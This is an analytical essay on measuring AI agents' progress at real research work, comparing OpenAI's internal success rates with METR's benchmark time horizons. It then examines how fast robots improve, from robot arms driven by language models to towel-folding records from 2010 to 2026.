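In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* became the first publication by an AI company to give detailed figures on how often agents succeed at the work its own staff give them. OpenAI used an AI classifier to estimate how long each task in its researchers' coding-agent sessions would take a person, and to judge whether the agent had succeeded. The company left out sessions with an uncertain outcome, and its chart of success rates over time also omits points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. Success rates generally rose from January to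 July at several task lengths.

This method is more realistic than METR's but less precise. It uses tasks that researchers actually wanted done, but an AI system estimated their length and graded the results, whereas METR times people on many of its tasks and scores the results with a fixed program. Leaving out uncertain outcomes probably makes the agents look better than they are, because open-ended tasks are the hardest to grade. People also helped the agents, stepping in at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours in the six months before the post.

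*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 November, gives new figures. From March to October, the agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate varied widely by type of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs, but only 35% for launching them and 25% for writing code to run models for users. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, adds 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments in which OpenAI trains and tests models. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) lists broader categories, with rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building infrastructure.

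Researchers value the agents highly despite these failures. In a survey, the median researcher would have given up 30% of the team's computing power to keep the best coding agents for three months or, in answer to a separate question, 40% of its staff. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports that 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer with a 2024 model. An agent that fails half the time is evidently still very useful to someone who can recognise the failures and try something else.

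Google DeepMind published a similar chart with its Gemini 4 Argon model (model card updated 13 October, according to the company's *Model cards*). The chart covers only one period, so it can't show how fast Google's agents are improving.

### A gap of about five doublings

Ramez Naam, an author and investor, used these figures to argue in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that the famous charts are badly misleading about real work. He calculates that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. Benchmark-based estimates are roughly nine hours and six hours, or 33 and 41 times as long. The gap is more than 100-fold for the original version of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the AI Futures Project in which AI takes over AI research within a few years.

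Naam estimated the nine hours and the six hours from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, using a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points. The longest 80% horizon he cites from METR's chart is 4 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. Some of the gap may therefore come from the conversion. ErnestScribbler found that the underlying horizons could also be off by a factor of about two.

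Part of the gap probably comes from differences in whose time is being estimated. METR's times come from skilled people who are new to the project, and Naam notes that an expert in the field could be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own researchers, who know their code, adjusting for a tenfold difference would leave only 3.3-fold and 4.1-fold gaps, or about two doublings each. But OpenAI defines task length only as the estimated time a human would take, and that human could also be a newcomer.

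Requests that fail regardless of length, because the instructions make no sense or a tool is broken, shorten the 80% horizon more than the 50% horizon. If 10% of requests fail this way and the slope is 0.6, the 50% horizon falls by about a quarter and the 80% horizon by more than half. If 20% fail this way, the agent can't reach 80% on even the easiest tasks, so it has no 80% horizon. METR's suite contains few such tasks, because benchmark developers remove the ones that turn out to be broken. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to 16 minutes to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools. He says that the uncertainty in this adjustment doesn't change his conclusions much, but he is adjusting an 80% horizon, the measure most sensitive to these failures.

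The gap is too large to dismiss, and anyone who expects an agent to do a day of unsupervised research because of METR's chart will be disappointed. But if the gap stays constant, performance on real work still improves exponentially, only later. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which take 18 months at METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months and just under three years at the original seven months. Naam makes the same point, noting that even a 100-fold difference is only seven doublings.

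### Is real work improving more slowly?

Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening. He writes that at 80% success, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than an extrapolation of METR's chart predicts. If this continues, the doubling time for real work will be longer than the one measured on benchmarks, and the lag between them will keep growing.

Faisal reports that the gap has roughly tripled since June. If the agents didn't get worse, the forecast must have at least tripled in those four months, which means a doubling time of two and a half months or less. METR's trend is slower than that, so either the gap is relative to a steeper forecast, such as *AI 2027*, or the agents' measured reliability fell.

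Over those four months, METR's trend predicts only a little more than one doubling. According to the iXBT article, OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch's own estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. By Naam's rule of thumb, 16.4 points a year means a doubling every 3.7 months, which also gives a little more than one doubling over the period. The dispute about growth is therefore whether a time horizon measured in minutes doubled between June and October or grew by less.

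OpenAI's success rates for March and October allow a rough check over a slightly longer period. If each range of task lengths is represented by its geometric midpoint (about 2.8 and 5.7 hours), METR's formula gives a success curve for each month. The table shows the horizons on those curves.

| Required success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
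| 25% | 2.5 hours | 11.7 hours | 3.2 months |
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 h 13 min | 5.0 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

At a 25% success rate, performance on real work at OpenAI has been improving slightly faster than METR's trend. At 80%, it has hardly improved, as Naam found, because the odds of success rose more on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones, which flattened the curve. The 80% horizons are also far below the shortest tasks in the data, which take two hours, so a small change in the success rates moves them a lot. If the October rate for tasks of four to eight hours had been 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 24 minutes, with a doubling time of under eight months, so worse performance would have looked like faster improvement.

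Using one slope for both months avoids this oddity, and it also worked best on METR's data. With a slope of 0.6, the rise in OpenAI's success rates amounts to 1.9 doublings in seven months, or one every 3.6 months. The exact match with METR's figure is luck, but the slopes fitted to March and October separately (0.69 and 0.46) also give doubling times between 2.8 and 4.2 months. OpenAI's figures are therefore compatible with performance improving as fast on real tasks as on benchmark tasks, but also with Naam's view that reliable performance has improved much less.

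Naam's horizons of nine and 16 minutes fall in the range where Nguyen and Fithian found that the time METR's tasks take humans barely tracks how hard they are for AI. If the same were true of OpenAI's tasks, a small improvement in the agents should have quickly raised the 80% horizon from 16 minutes to 30. The horizon didn't rise that quickly, which is a point in Naam's favour, but nobody has checked whether OpenAI's tasks are like METR's in this range.

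### Changing tasks

None of these calculations can distinguish an improvement in the agents from a change in the mix of tasks. OpenAI warned that part of the rise in its success rates may come from changes in what researchers choose to delegate. Suppose agents succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of difficult coding tasks throughout the year. If monitoring grows from a fifth of these requests to three fifths, the overall success rate rises from 36% to 57% even though the agents haven't improved. Something like this may have happened, since OpenAI's September post lists monitoring and technical help among the categories that grew notably from January to August.

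The mix of tasks can also hide progress. As agents improve, researchers trust them with harder and less clearly defined work, and OpenAI says its researchers have been delegating more high-level tasks. Two tasks that would each take a person three hours can differ widely in difficulty, so success rates for tasks of a given length could stay flat even as the agents improve. Nobody outside the company can tell which effect is larger.

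OpenAI also changed its method between September and November, according to Naam, so the two sets of figures can't simply be joined into one series.

One solution is to hold the task constant. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to make a program for fine-tuning an AI model run faster. METR randomly assigned them to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because assignment was random, people couldn't have given the newer model easier work. But a program's running time is easy to measure, so the experiment doesn't cover tasks where the standard of success is unclear.

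A longer period of data would also make it easier to tell the possible growth rates apart. Over four months, the horizon grows by a factor of 2.2 if it doubles every 3.6 months and 1.5 if it doubles every seven, and changes in the task mix could easily produce that difference. Over a year, the factors are 10 and 3.3, while a horizon that doubles every 19 months grows by only about half. If OpenAI and Google keep publishing success rates, with the same method and a breakdown by type of task, it should be possible to distinguish these rates by late 2027. The evidence so far establishes that there is a large gap between benchmarks and real work, but not that performance on real work is growing more slowly.

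### Tasks that need judgment

There is good reason to expect slower progress on open-ended work. Reinforcement learning, which has driven much of the improvement in coding and mathematics, needs a way to tell which answers are correct. As Newsroom America notes in its summary of an MIT Technology Review article, this is harder when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. If agents learn mainly from tasks that a program can grade, they could keep improving rapidly at those tasks but slowly at others.

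In the November 2026 update of its time-horizon chart, Kinniment and colleagues at METR included tasks that directly test whether results carry over to real work. In one, AI models had to design new evaluations of AI systems for METR's own research. METR's staff scored the designs and found none of them useful. In another, the models had to score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people. In September, METR (2026) had used a similar test, a set of rated conceptual arguments, to evaluate Claude Opus 5.5 before its release.

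The models have nevertheless improved at designing evaluations. METR placed the best models of a year earlier "clearly below the bar", and it now rates newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". Presumably a design can be just above that bar and still not be worth adopting. These labels only rank the models, so we can't calculate a doubling time from them. The improvement from one label to the other might be small, or it might be most of what is needed to produce a useful design.

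METR included only a few judgment tasks, so it is hard to predict how quickly models will improve at them. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, who has long been sceptical of forecasts based on benchmarks, called the more creative evaluations a welcome change and was not surprised that the models fell short on open-ended tasks. He said a fuller understanding will take much more work. Some of that work is slow because a person has to read and judge each answer.

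## Why physical tasks may follow a different trend

The work that OpenAI and Google measured is still done on a computer. Folding towels, operating on patients and cooking dinner also require manual skill, and there is much less evidence that machines improve exponentially at such work. As with open-ended work, it is unclear whether robots only lag behind software agents or also improve more slowly.

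Outside software, METR found similar exponential trends but very different time horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. Horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen, for example, are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks. *Where's my ten minute AGI* cites OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer chores, on which people scored about 73% and took a median of about 112 seconds. The best AI systems scored a little over 40%, at a time when their horizon on METR's chart was roughly an hour of programming. Yet horizons for computer use have grown about as fast as those for software, as the survey *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (Grid Robotics, 2026) points out. At the original doubling time of seven months, the 40- to 100-fold gap amounts to a delay of three to four years.

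Robots may be held back more than software agents that operate a screen. The survey attributes the success of software agents to four conditions: they read and write text directly, programs can check their results, decades of public code provide training data, and developers can copy and reset the test environment at almost no cost. An agent that operates a screen mainly loses the direct text interface. A robot is worse off in all four respects, including the plentiful data and cheap practice that determine how much a model can learn before it is deployed.

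### A first trend line for robot arms

Nobody seems to have published a time horizon for robots in METR's sense. *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) came closest. It connected nine general-purpose language models to a real pair of robot arms and let each model decide where the grippers should move next. The six tasks included stacking bowls, capping a pen and storing objects in a safe. Each model had 20 attempts per task, with up to 40 actions per attempt, and earned partial credit for completed steps. The paper then fitted a line through the record scores, as METR does. Between July and October 2026, the record doubled every 53.9 days (95% interval 36.1 to 59.5), about twice as fast as METR's latest trend for software.

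The two rates aren't comparable, because a time horizon can grow without limit, while a score can't exceed 100%. The best model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, scored 48.4%, so the record can double only once more, however good robots become. The line also covers only about two doublings, compared with more than fourteen on METR's chart. GPT-6 Astra, one of the models tested, graded the footage of every attempt, and *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* reports that AI judges of robot tasks tend to report success when the evidence is ambiguous. But if Astra inflated all the scores by the same proportion, the doubling time would not change.

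Speed has no such ceiling. The fastest model completed 12.4 steps per hour in July and 54.4 in September, a 4.4-fold increase in 57 days. But the September record holder, GPT-6 Astra, ran on an "ultrafast" service that OpenAI sells at a higher price. On the normal service it completed 31.5 steps per hour, so a factor of 1.7 came from paying for faster answers. The record pace cost $4.51 per step, or about $245 an hour.

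The software between the model and the robot can matter as much as the model. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes another experiment by Robocurve, the group behind the trend line. Robocurve gave Astra tools for adjusting the arms' speed and sending several commands at once. Astra then stood three bottles upright in 10 out of 10 attempts instead of 5, the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4, and the cost per attempt fell from $164 to under $13. On RoboDojo, the benchmark from which Leet and colleagues took their tasks, published scores for this same model range from 22% to 85%, a difference of nearly two doublings, depending on the tools, hints and practice researchers allowed.

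A trend line combining results from different papers would therefore be close to worthless. Leet and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same arms and controls for every model, but their record covers only four months. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* answers the question of how quickly robots are advancing with "The honest answer is I don't know".

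### Why human time is a poor scale for robots

Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist whose forecasts relied on computing power, is that reasoning is easier for machines than seeing and moving. According to Ma's *Transforming the Future of AI and Robotics with Multimodal LLMs*, high-level reasoning needs little computation, while basic sensorimotor skills need a lot. GPT-6 Astra is an example. According to Understanding Robots, it excelled at RoboDojo tasks that take some general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number, but struggled with tasks that take precision, such as inserting tubes into a rack. The best specialised robot models had the opposite strengths.

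The time a task takes a person misses this difference entirely. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* lists results for a humanoid robot with dexterous hands. It succeeded at unscrewing a light bulb in 92% of attempts, but at screwing one in only 36%. Either job takes a person a few seconds. On METR's success curve, with the illustrative slope β of 0.6, a gap of that size would correspond to tasks that differ in length by a factor of more than 30. (The robot probably finds unscrewing easier because the bulb is already in the thread.)

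Tasks that take people longer can even be easier for robots. In *Where Autonomy Works*, Rivière and Denain (2026) assessed robots on 14 tasks for Epoch AI. Robots were already delivering meals to paying customers, which takes a person many minutes, and inspecting underwater pipes on dives of up to two hours. Taking a full bag out of a kitchen bin and closing the bag takes a person perhaps half a minute, but the best robots Rivière and Denain found for that job had not done either step.

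If the time a task takes humans barely predicts whether a machine will succeed at it, the machine's time horizon becomes very unstable. Raising an agent's ability score α by 0.3 multiplies its horizon by 1.4 when the slope β is 0.6, but by 8 when β is 0.1. Replacing a few light-bulb tasks with deliveries could change a robot's horizon from seconds to hours without any improvement in the robot.

Researchers therefore need other units to measure progress in robotics. Success rates at fixed tasks, steps per hour and cost per step are easier to interpret, although researchers can't use any of them to rank towel folding against surgery.

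### The 100,000-year data gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at UC Berkeley and the company Ambi Robotics, has popularised the argument that progress in robotics is likely to be slower because robots have far less data to learn from. *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (Goldberg, 2025) compares robots' data with the text and images used to train large AI models. Goldberg's *How to Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* converts those words and images into time at commonly accepted rates, which gives around 100,000 years, or 877 million hours.

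Robot data accumulates much more slowly because someone usually has to operate a robot to produce it. For DROID, a collection of robot-arm recordings, 50 people on three continents spent twelve months collecting about 350 hours. Google DeepMind trained its newest robot model, Gemini Robotics 2.5, partly on 5,000 hours of touch data, according to Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026). *Genie Sim 3.0* (2026) provides more than 10,000 hours of simulated robot work. Goldberg reports in a seminar abstract that Ambi's parcel-sorting robots have recorded 200,000 hours.

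| Robot data | Hours | Factor by which 100,000 years is larger | Doublings needed to close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROID | 350 | 2.5 million | 21 |
| Touch data for Gemini Robotics 2.5 | 5,000 | 175,000 | 17 |
| *Genie Sim 3.0* (simulated) | 10,000 | 88,000 | 16 |
| Ambi Robotics | 200,000 | 4,400 | 12 |

Hours of robot data are a crude measure that can overstate or understate how much useful training data a robot has. Ambi's 200,000 hours come from 100 million parcels, so they contain a lot of repetition, and Goldberg says only that they close the gap for "a practical subclass of robot skills". But robots can also learn from other data, and developers now usually start with a model already trained on text, images or video, then add recordings of the task.

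Those recordings can be surprisingly few. The company Physical Intelligence attempted the Robot Olympics, a set of household challenges that included opening a lock with a key and spreading peanut butter. Rivière and Denain report that it collected under nine hours of data for most of the tasks. The challenges' creator had assumed some would require force sensors, but the company's robots used only cameras. In Scientific American's *He built the ultest test for humanoid robots*, he admits that he "wildly underestimated" what vision and simple grippers could do. The robots succeeded only about 52% of the time on average, however, and the company didn't show them opening locks they hadn't trained on. A few hours of data can teach a narrow skill with moderate reliability, but Goldberg's gap is about robots that can do almost anything.

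Simulation is the cheapest way to get more data, and it works very well for walking. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* cites Rudin and colleagues (2022), whose four-legged robot learned to walk on uneven ground in about twenty minutes because thousands of simulated copies practised in parallel. *Genie Sim 3.0* applies simulation to handling objects and finds that simulated data can effectively replace real data "under controlled conditions". But simulators have only begun to cover soft objects and liquids, so they help least with towels, food and human tissue.

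Videos of people at work are also plentiful, but they usually lack labels for the exact positions of the hands and never record how hard a person is pressing.

Goldberg's preferred source of data is robots that already earn money. At 20 hours a day each, 100,000 robots would record 100,000 years of work in about 14 months. That number of robots is plausible, since Amazon alone has deployed over a million, most of them with limited autonomy. Progress could also compound, because better robots would sell in larger numbers and record more data, which would improve the next generation. But customers would first have to buy robots that aren't yet very capable, which is why Goldberg recommends using conventional engineering to make them useful first.

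### Contact, wear and real time

Cameras can't show how heavy or slippery an object is, or how firmly a gripper is holding it. In Leet and colleagues' bowl-stacking task, the robot arms had to pinch the thin wall of a bowl. The sensor gave the same reading whether the gripper was holding a bowl this way or had closed on nothing, so the only reliable check was to try lifting the bowl. The five stronger models did this consistently and finished the task in at least 70% of attempts. The four weaker ones often misread the sensor and tried again to grasp bowls they were already holding. They finished in at most 25% of attempts.

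Physical mistakes are also harder to undo. When one of the stronger models got a low score, it had usually knocked something off the table, bumped the safe shut too early or squeezed a pen lid so that it shot out of reach. A software agent can often recover from a comparable error by restoring an earlier version of its files. In Ord's model, where agents fail through fatal mistakes, a robot therefore has a higher hazard than a software agent that makes equally many mistakes. If the share of mistakes that are fatal stays the same, the higher hazard shortens the horizon by a fixed factor but doesn't change the doubling time. The doubling time would lengthen if developers eliminated recoverable mistakes faster than fatal ones.

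Robots also wear out and overheat. Gemini 4 Argon sometimes took so long to reason that an arm overheated while holding an awkward position, which ended the attempt. Zhang and colleagues stopped another test after 33 attempts because GPT-6 Astra kept commanding movements that damaged the hardware. Even small changes to the equipment can lower a robot's success rate. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* summarises a simulation study in which Cui and colleagues altered only details such as the camera mounting and the gripper pads. Under the largest changes, the average success rate of eight robot models fell from 93% to 51%.

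Physical practice also takes time. METR needs about 1,000 runs to test a new model and could in theory finish them in a day by running them in parallel. One robot working around the clock on a one-minute task, such as folding a towel, needs almost two years to make a million attempts, even with no time spent resetting the towel between them. Using more robots shortens the wait proportionally, but each one costs money and needs space, maintenance and often a person to reset the scene.

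Computation also adds to the time robots take at present, but it should be easier to reduce than the time spent moving. Many tests pause the simulated world while a language model decides what to do. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* cites an estimate for RoboDojo of 55 minutes of computation, on average, for tasks that allow between 8 and 76 seconds of movement. Faster chips and smaller models can keep reducing the computation time, but they can't change how long an object takes to fall or a sauce takes to set. This is a reason to expect robot speed to improve rapidly for some years, then more slowly once movement takes up most of the time.

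### Signs that robots are catching up

Robotics is starting to benefit from broad pre-training, which helped language models improve quickly. Rivière and Denain describe a Toyota Research Institute test that compared a broadly trained robot policy, fine-tuned for various tasks, with policies trained for a single task each. In 1,800 real and 47,000 simulated attempts, the broadly trained policy did as well or better on nearly all tasks. Physical Intelligence trained another policy on data from about 104 homes. In homes it had never seen, that policy performed nearly as well as one trained directly in the test homes. These results show that varied data helps robots, but they don't establish a scaling law, which would have to specify how much the error rate falls each time the data doubles. Without that number, nobody can use growth in robot data to forecast performance.

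Gemini Robotics 2.5 is the best recent example of a general robot model working in a factory. Google DeepMind announced it in November 2026, along with a test at two Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz y publica una prueba* (2026) describes how humanoid robots took loose metal brackets out of bins and placed them in trays in the order each car on the production line required. The robots succeeded 96% of the time in what the company calls a pilot.

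Rivière and Denain put the reliability of established warehouse robots at over 99%, and possibly 99.9%. Going from 96% to 99.9% means cutting failures 40-fold, or halving them a little more than five times. The 96% may be the success rate for single brackets. If so, and if a tray holds 20, only 44% of trays would be correct without repairs, although the robots did fix some gaps on their own.

The speed of DeepMind's progress may matter more for the trend. Success rates rose by 30 to 100% over the previous version, depending on the task, and the robots worked 20 to 30% faster. Infobae reports that the new model can learn tasks in weeks instead of months. DeepMind used Gemini 4 Argon to generate thousands of simulated trials from one recorded scene and to find out why attempts failed. Progress in software can therefore speed up robotics even if robots never follow METR's trend.

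Language models can also control robots directly, but their success depends on how much of the movement they handle. In tests published in July 2026, Anthropic found that they mostly failed when they had to drive a robot's joints themselves, but could complete real navigation and manipulation tasks when they supervised a controller that another developer had trained. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, was a clear advance because it could position a gripper precisely without a specialised model. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* quotes the Yale doctoral student Haoxiang You, who said that Astra was "not very useful" yet but had shocked people in the field.

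In November, the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave nine language models control of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, while a separate program kept it balanced. The models could practise each of ten household and industrial tasks five times before attempting it with new room layouts and lighting. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. Its average score, which includes partial credit, was 71, compared with 46 for September's GPT-6 Astra.

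But the averages combine tasks that every model has mastered with tasks that none can do. All nine models got full marks for walking through a warehouse without moving the packages. None got a single piece of laundry into a washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they placed five dishes in total. Every successful attempt to put a box on a shelf involved pressing it between the robot's palms, without using the fingers. Once a model has mastered the tasks that don't require grasping, its average can rise further only if its grasping improves, and past gains on the other tasks are no guide to how soon that will happen. (Specialised laundry robots already do far better, so the task itself isn't out of reach.)

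### Driving as a precedent

Driving shows that a physical task can go from demonstrations to wide use. Rivière and Denain consider driverless taxis the best-known success of robot navigation. Waymo, a sister company of Google, gives hundreds of thousands of rides a week with nobody at the wheel. Based on its own analyses, it reports that its cars are in far fewer injury crashes per mile than cars driven by humans.

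Driving came first partly because navigation tolerates small errors. Rivière and Denain point out that a robot can be 10 centimetres off when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. Driving also involves avoiding contact with other objects, so developers don't have to solve the problems of grip and force, and simulations match reality more closely. Driving is therefore weak evidence about surgery or cooking, which depend on contact.

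Driving also requires a success rate far above any on METR's chart. At one serious failure per thousand rides, 100,000 rides would produce 100 serious failures. A 50% or even a 99% horizon is therefore almost no help in judging whether a driverless car is ready. Between demonstration and wide use, developers mostly have to make rare failures rarer, and each further reduction takes more miles to confirm.

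Commercial navigation robots are widely used, but Rivière and Denain note that they still work within geographical limits, and sometimes under human monitoring. A taxi company can leave out the hardest roads and still run its cars on the rest.

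## Towel folding from 2010 to 2026

Engineers have timed robots folding towels since 2010, so the record covers more than twice as many years as METR's chart of time horizons. But nobody has repeated the same test over those 16 years. Each laboratory or company has chosen its own items, time limits and definition of success, and most recent figures come from companies testing their own robots.

### From 25 minutes to 90 seconds

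The record begins with the PR2, a general-purpose robot with two arms and a wheeled base. Maitin-Shepard, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2010), in *Cloth grasp point detection based on multiple-view geometric cues*, described software that found the corners of a towel from its shape alone, using views from several angles, so the pattern on the fabric made no difference. The robot picked up a towel that lay crumpled on a table and changed its grip several times, partly with the towel in the air and partly on the table. Then it folded the towel and put it on a stack. (IEEE Spectrum was charmed by the little pat with which the robot smoothed each one.)

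The PR2 folded 50 out of 50 towels it had never seen before, and then a pile of five. It made mistakes in 22 of the 50 trials but recovered each time. A towel took 1,478 seconds on average, or almost 25 minutes. The achievement was handling a soft object at all. As Ness (2010) pointed out, robots had been assembling cars for decades, but a towel changes shape whenever something touches it.

In 2011 the same laboratory got the PR2 to handle seven articles of various types, with much simpler visual processing. By 2015, Abbeel's robot needed about 90 seconds per towel.

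Going from 1,478 seconds to 90 is a 16-fold improvement, or four halvings in five years, one every 15 months. Two measurements can't show that a decline is exponential, because an exponential curve fits any two points. If the time had kept halving at that rate for another ten years, it would have halved eight more times and reached a third of a second by 2025, about as long as a dropped towel takes to fall half a metre. The Globalist's calculation with Moore's law gave a slower decline, reaching 1.4 seconds in 2034.

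### Speed after 2015

Robots still take about as long to fold a garment as Abbeel's robot took to fold a towel in 2015. SpeedFolding, a system that researchers from Berkeley and the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology presented in 2022, folded 30 to 40 garments an hour, or one every 90 to 120 seconds. This was roughly an eightfold gain over earlier systems, which had averaged three to six an hour, according to Michigan Public (2022). Dyna Robotics, which builds stationary pairs of robot arms for commercial laundry work, later reached about 40 shirts an hour, or 90 seconds each. The Californian startup Sunday reports a median of 2 minutes 13 seconds per garment for its wheeled home robot, Memo, in *ACT-2 Preview* (2026).

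Robots have probably become faster at folding towels, but by much less than the extrapolation predicts. The French startup Gobano Robotics has a purpose-built robot that picks white towels out of a heap in an industrial laundry. *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 2026) reports the company's figures for an 18-hour shift, a 99.5% success rate and 68% of a human worker's throughput. If a worker there folds a towel in 15 seconds, the robot would need 22 seconds, about a quarter of the 2015 time. The time would then have halved twice in eleven years, compared with nine times under the earlier trend.

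| Year | Robot | Items | Time per item | Success rate | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | PR2 | unseen towels | 24 min 38 s | 50 of 50 | researchers |
| 2015 | Abbeel's robot | towels | about 90 s | – | researchers |
| 2022 | SpeedFolding | unseen garments | 90 to 120 s | 93% | researchers |
| 2025 | DYNA-1 | napkins | about 100 s | 99.4% | company |
| July 2026 | Memo | nine types of garment | 2 min 13 s (median) | 99.1% | company |
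| November 2026 | Gobano's robot | white towels | 68% of a worker's throughput | 99.5% | company |

The percentages of human speed depend on which human is used for comparison. The European's *Robot folds 800 napkins in 24 hours* reports that Dyna put its DYNA-1 model at 60% of human throughput. Rivière and Denain give the total as more than 850 napkins in 24 hours, or about one every 100 seconds. This implies that a person would take about a minute per napkin, so either the fold was elaborate or the human used for comparison was slow.

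Some of the slowness is deliberate. Sunday limits Memo's speed in software to avoid collisions in unfamiliar homes, and trains it to move at half a person's natural pace for most tasks. These limits don't fully explain the slowness, because Memo's median time for a T-shirt is 2 minutes 15 seconds, and at twice the speed it would still take over a minute. Much of the remaining time probably goes into finding edges and trying again. heise online describes a Dyna robot that often needs up to five attempts to grasp a corner.

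There is also less to gain from speed once a robot is moderately fast. Rivière and Denain point out that a home robot can be five times slower than its owner without losing its value if it works while the owner is out. In a laundry, a robot can make up for lower speed by working longer hours. At 68% of a worker's throughput, Gobano's robot does about 12 hours' worth of human work in an 18-hour shift, 50% more than one person does in an eight-hour day. Doubling its speed would still be worth money to the laundry, but not if the robot then dropped more towels or needed someone to watch it.

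### Counting failures

The PR2, the oldest robot in the table, has the highest success rate but is not the best robot, because its task was easier. It scored 100% on towels with no comparable time pressure, while SpeedFolding scored 93% on garments of different shapes and stiffness, in under two minutes each. The PR2's 50 successes are also too few to rule out a failure rate of several percent.

Newer systems use policies learned from recordings of the task instead of hand-written rules for finding corners. Physical Intelligence, which released its first such policy, π0, in 2024, reports 95% success on T-shirts and shorts but 75% on harder items such as jeans. Rivière and Denain found that the company's robots were about five times slower than a person at simple items like towels, at least ten times slower at jeans, and about twenty times slower with a T-shirt that was inside out. Figure's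 humanoid robot learned to fold towels in August 2025 and folded them at a similar speed. According to BGR's *China's Robot Schools Are Training Humanoids To Fold Clothes And Wipe Tables*, it learned skills such as tracing an edge with its thumb and untangling towels.

Memo failed on about 1% of T-shirts in 312 attempts, while Physical Intelligence's failure rate was 5% for T-shirts and shorts. The two tests were not equivalent, because the companies used different robots, clothes and rooms, and each judged its own folds. If they had been equivalent, the failure rate would have halved more than twice, probably within a year or so.

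The time limit can decide the result. In the towel test of *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026), which used six towels, any attempt longer than two minutes counted as a failure. *DeMaVLA* (2026) allowed five minutes, with 20 attempts per type of item. The PR2 would have scored close to zero in both. Memo would also fail most of the time under the two-minute rule, since more than half of its successful folds took longer. Sunday's chief executive, Tony Zhao, calls this problem "apples-to-oranges comparisons" in News Anyway's *Sunday Robotics Home Robot Folds Clothes in Unfamiliar Houses with 99.1% Success* (2026).

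A towel folded after a retry can also count as either a success or a failure. Gobano's founder, Ziad Khoury, wrote that the robots "try, fail sometimes, but eventually get there", so the 99.5% presumably includes every towel that was eventually folded. By that definition the PR2 scored 100%, although it folded only 56% of its towels without a misstep. Counting retries as successes is more useful for a laundry, as long as they don't take too long.

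Companies also report far better figures than some recent research. *Efficient-WAM* (2026) tested three robot models on towel folding after training each on 1,000 demonstrations. The two that predict both future video images and the robot's movements succeeded 65% and 60% of the time, while the third, Physical Intelligence's π0.5, did better. One suspected cause of the two models' failures was a difference between what the robot's cameras saw and the recordings used for training. A company that owns the robot and can keep correcting its failures for months has a large advantage over a research group that trains a model once and publishes the result. The company also has more reason to publish only good results.

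The strongest evidence of reliability comes from paid work. Dyna's system folded over 200,000 towels for ten clients of Monster Laundry in three months, and 99% of them passed the quality check. (A single robot would have had to fold one every 39 seconds, day and night, so Dyna probably used several.) The failure of about 2,000 towels is tolerable because someone can fold them again. 中村 (2026), in *家庭用ロボットは、なぜ洗濯物たたみから始まるのか*, similarly explains that robot companies are interested in laundry because clothes don't break when a robot drops them and a failure is unlikely to hurt anyone. Even so, the Japanese laundry robot Laundroid never went on sale, because its makers couldn't overcome its high cost and poor reliability.

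### Other people's clothes and homes

Sunday's July test is the most thorough so far of whether a robot can fold clothes in unfamiliar homes. Memo made 785 attempts at nine types of garment, in sizes from XXS to 8XL, starting from crumpled piles and baskets. Sunday collected no training data in those homes and used the same model throughout. The company set the grading rules in advance. One person graded each attempt from video, and a second reviewed the grade. Memo succeeded 778 times. Almost three quarters of those folds had no flaw under Sunday's rules, which allow edges to be up to two inches out of line.

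The test left out socks, bras and underwear, which people usually pair, sort or hang up. Memo had learned to fold piles of socks by October 2025, but Sunday hasn't published a comparable success rate for them. Towels appear in a demonstration but aren't among the nine types tested, so the 99.1% success rate doesn't include them.

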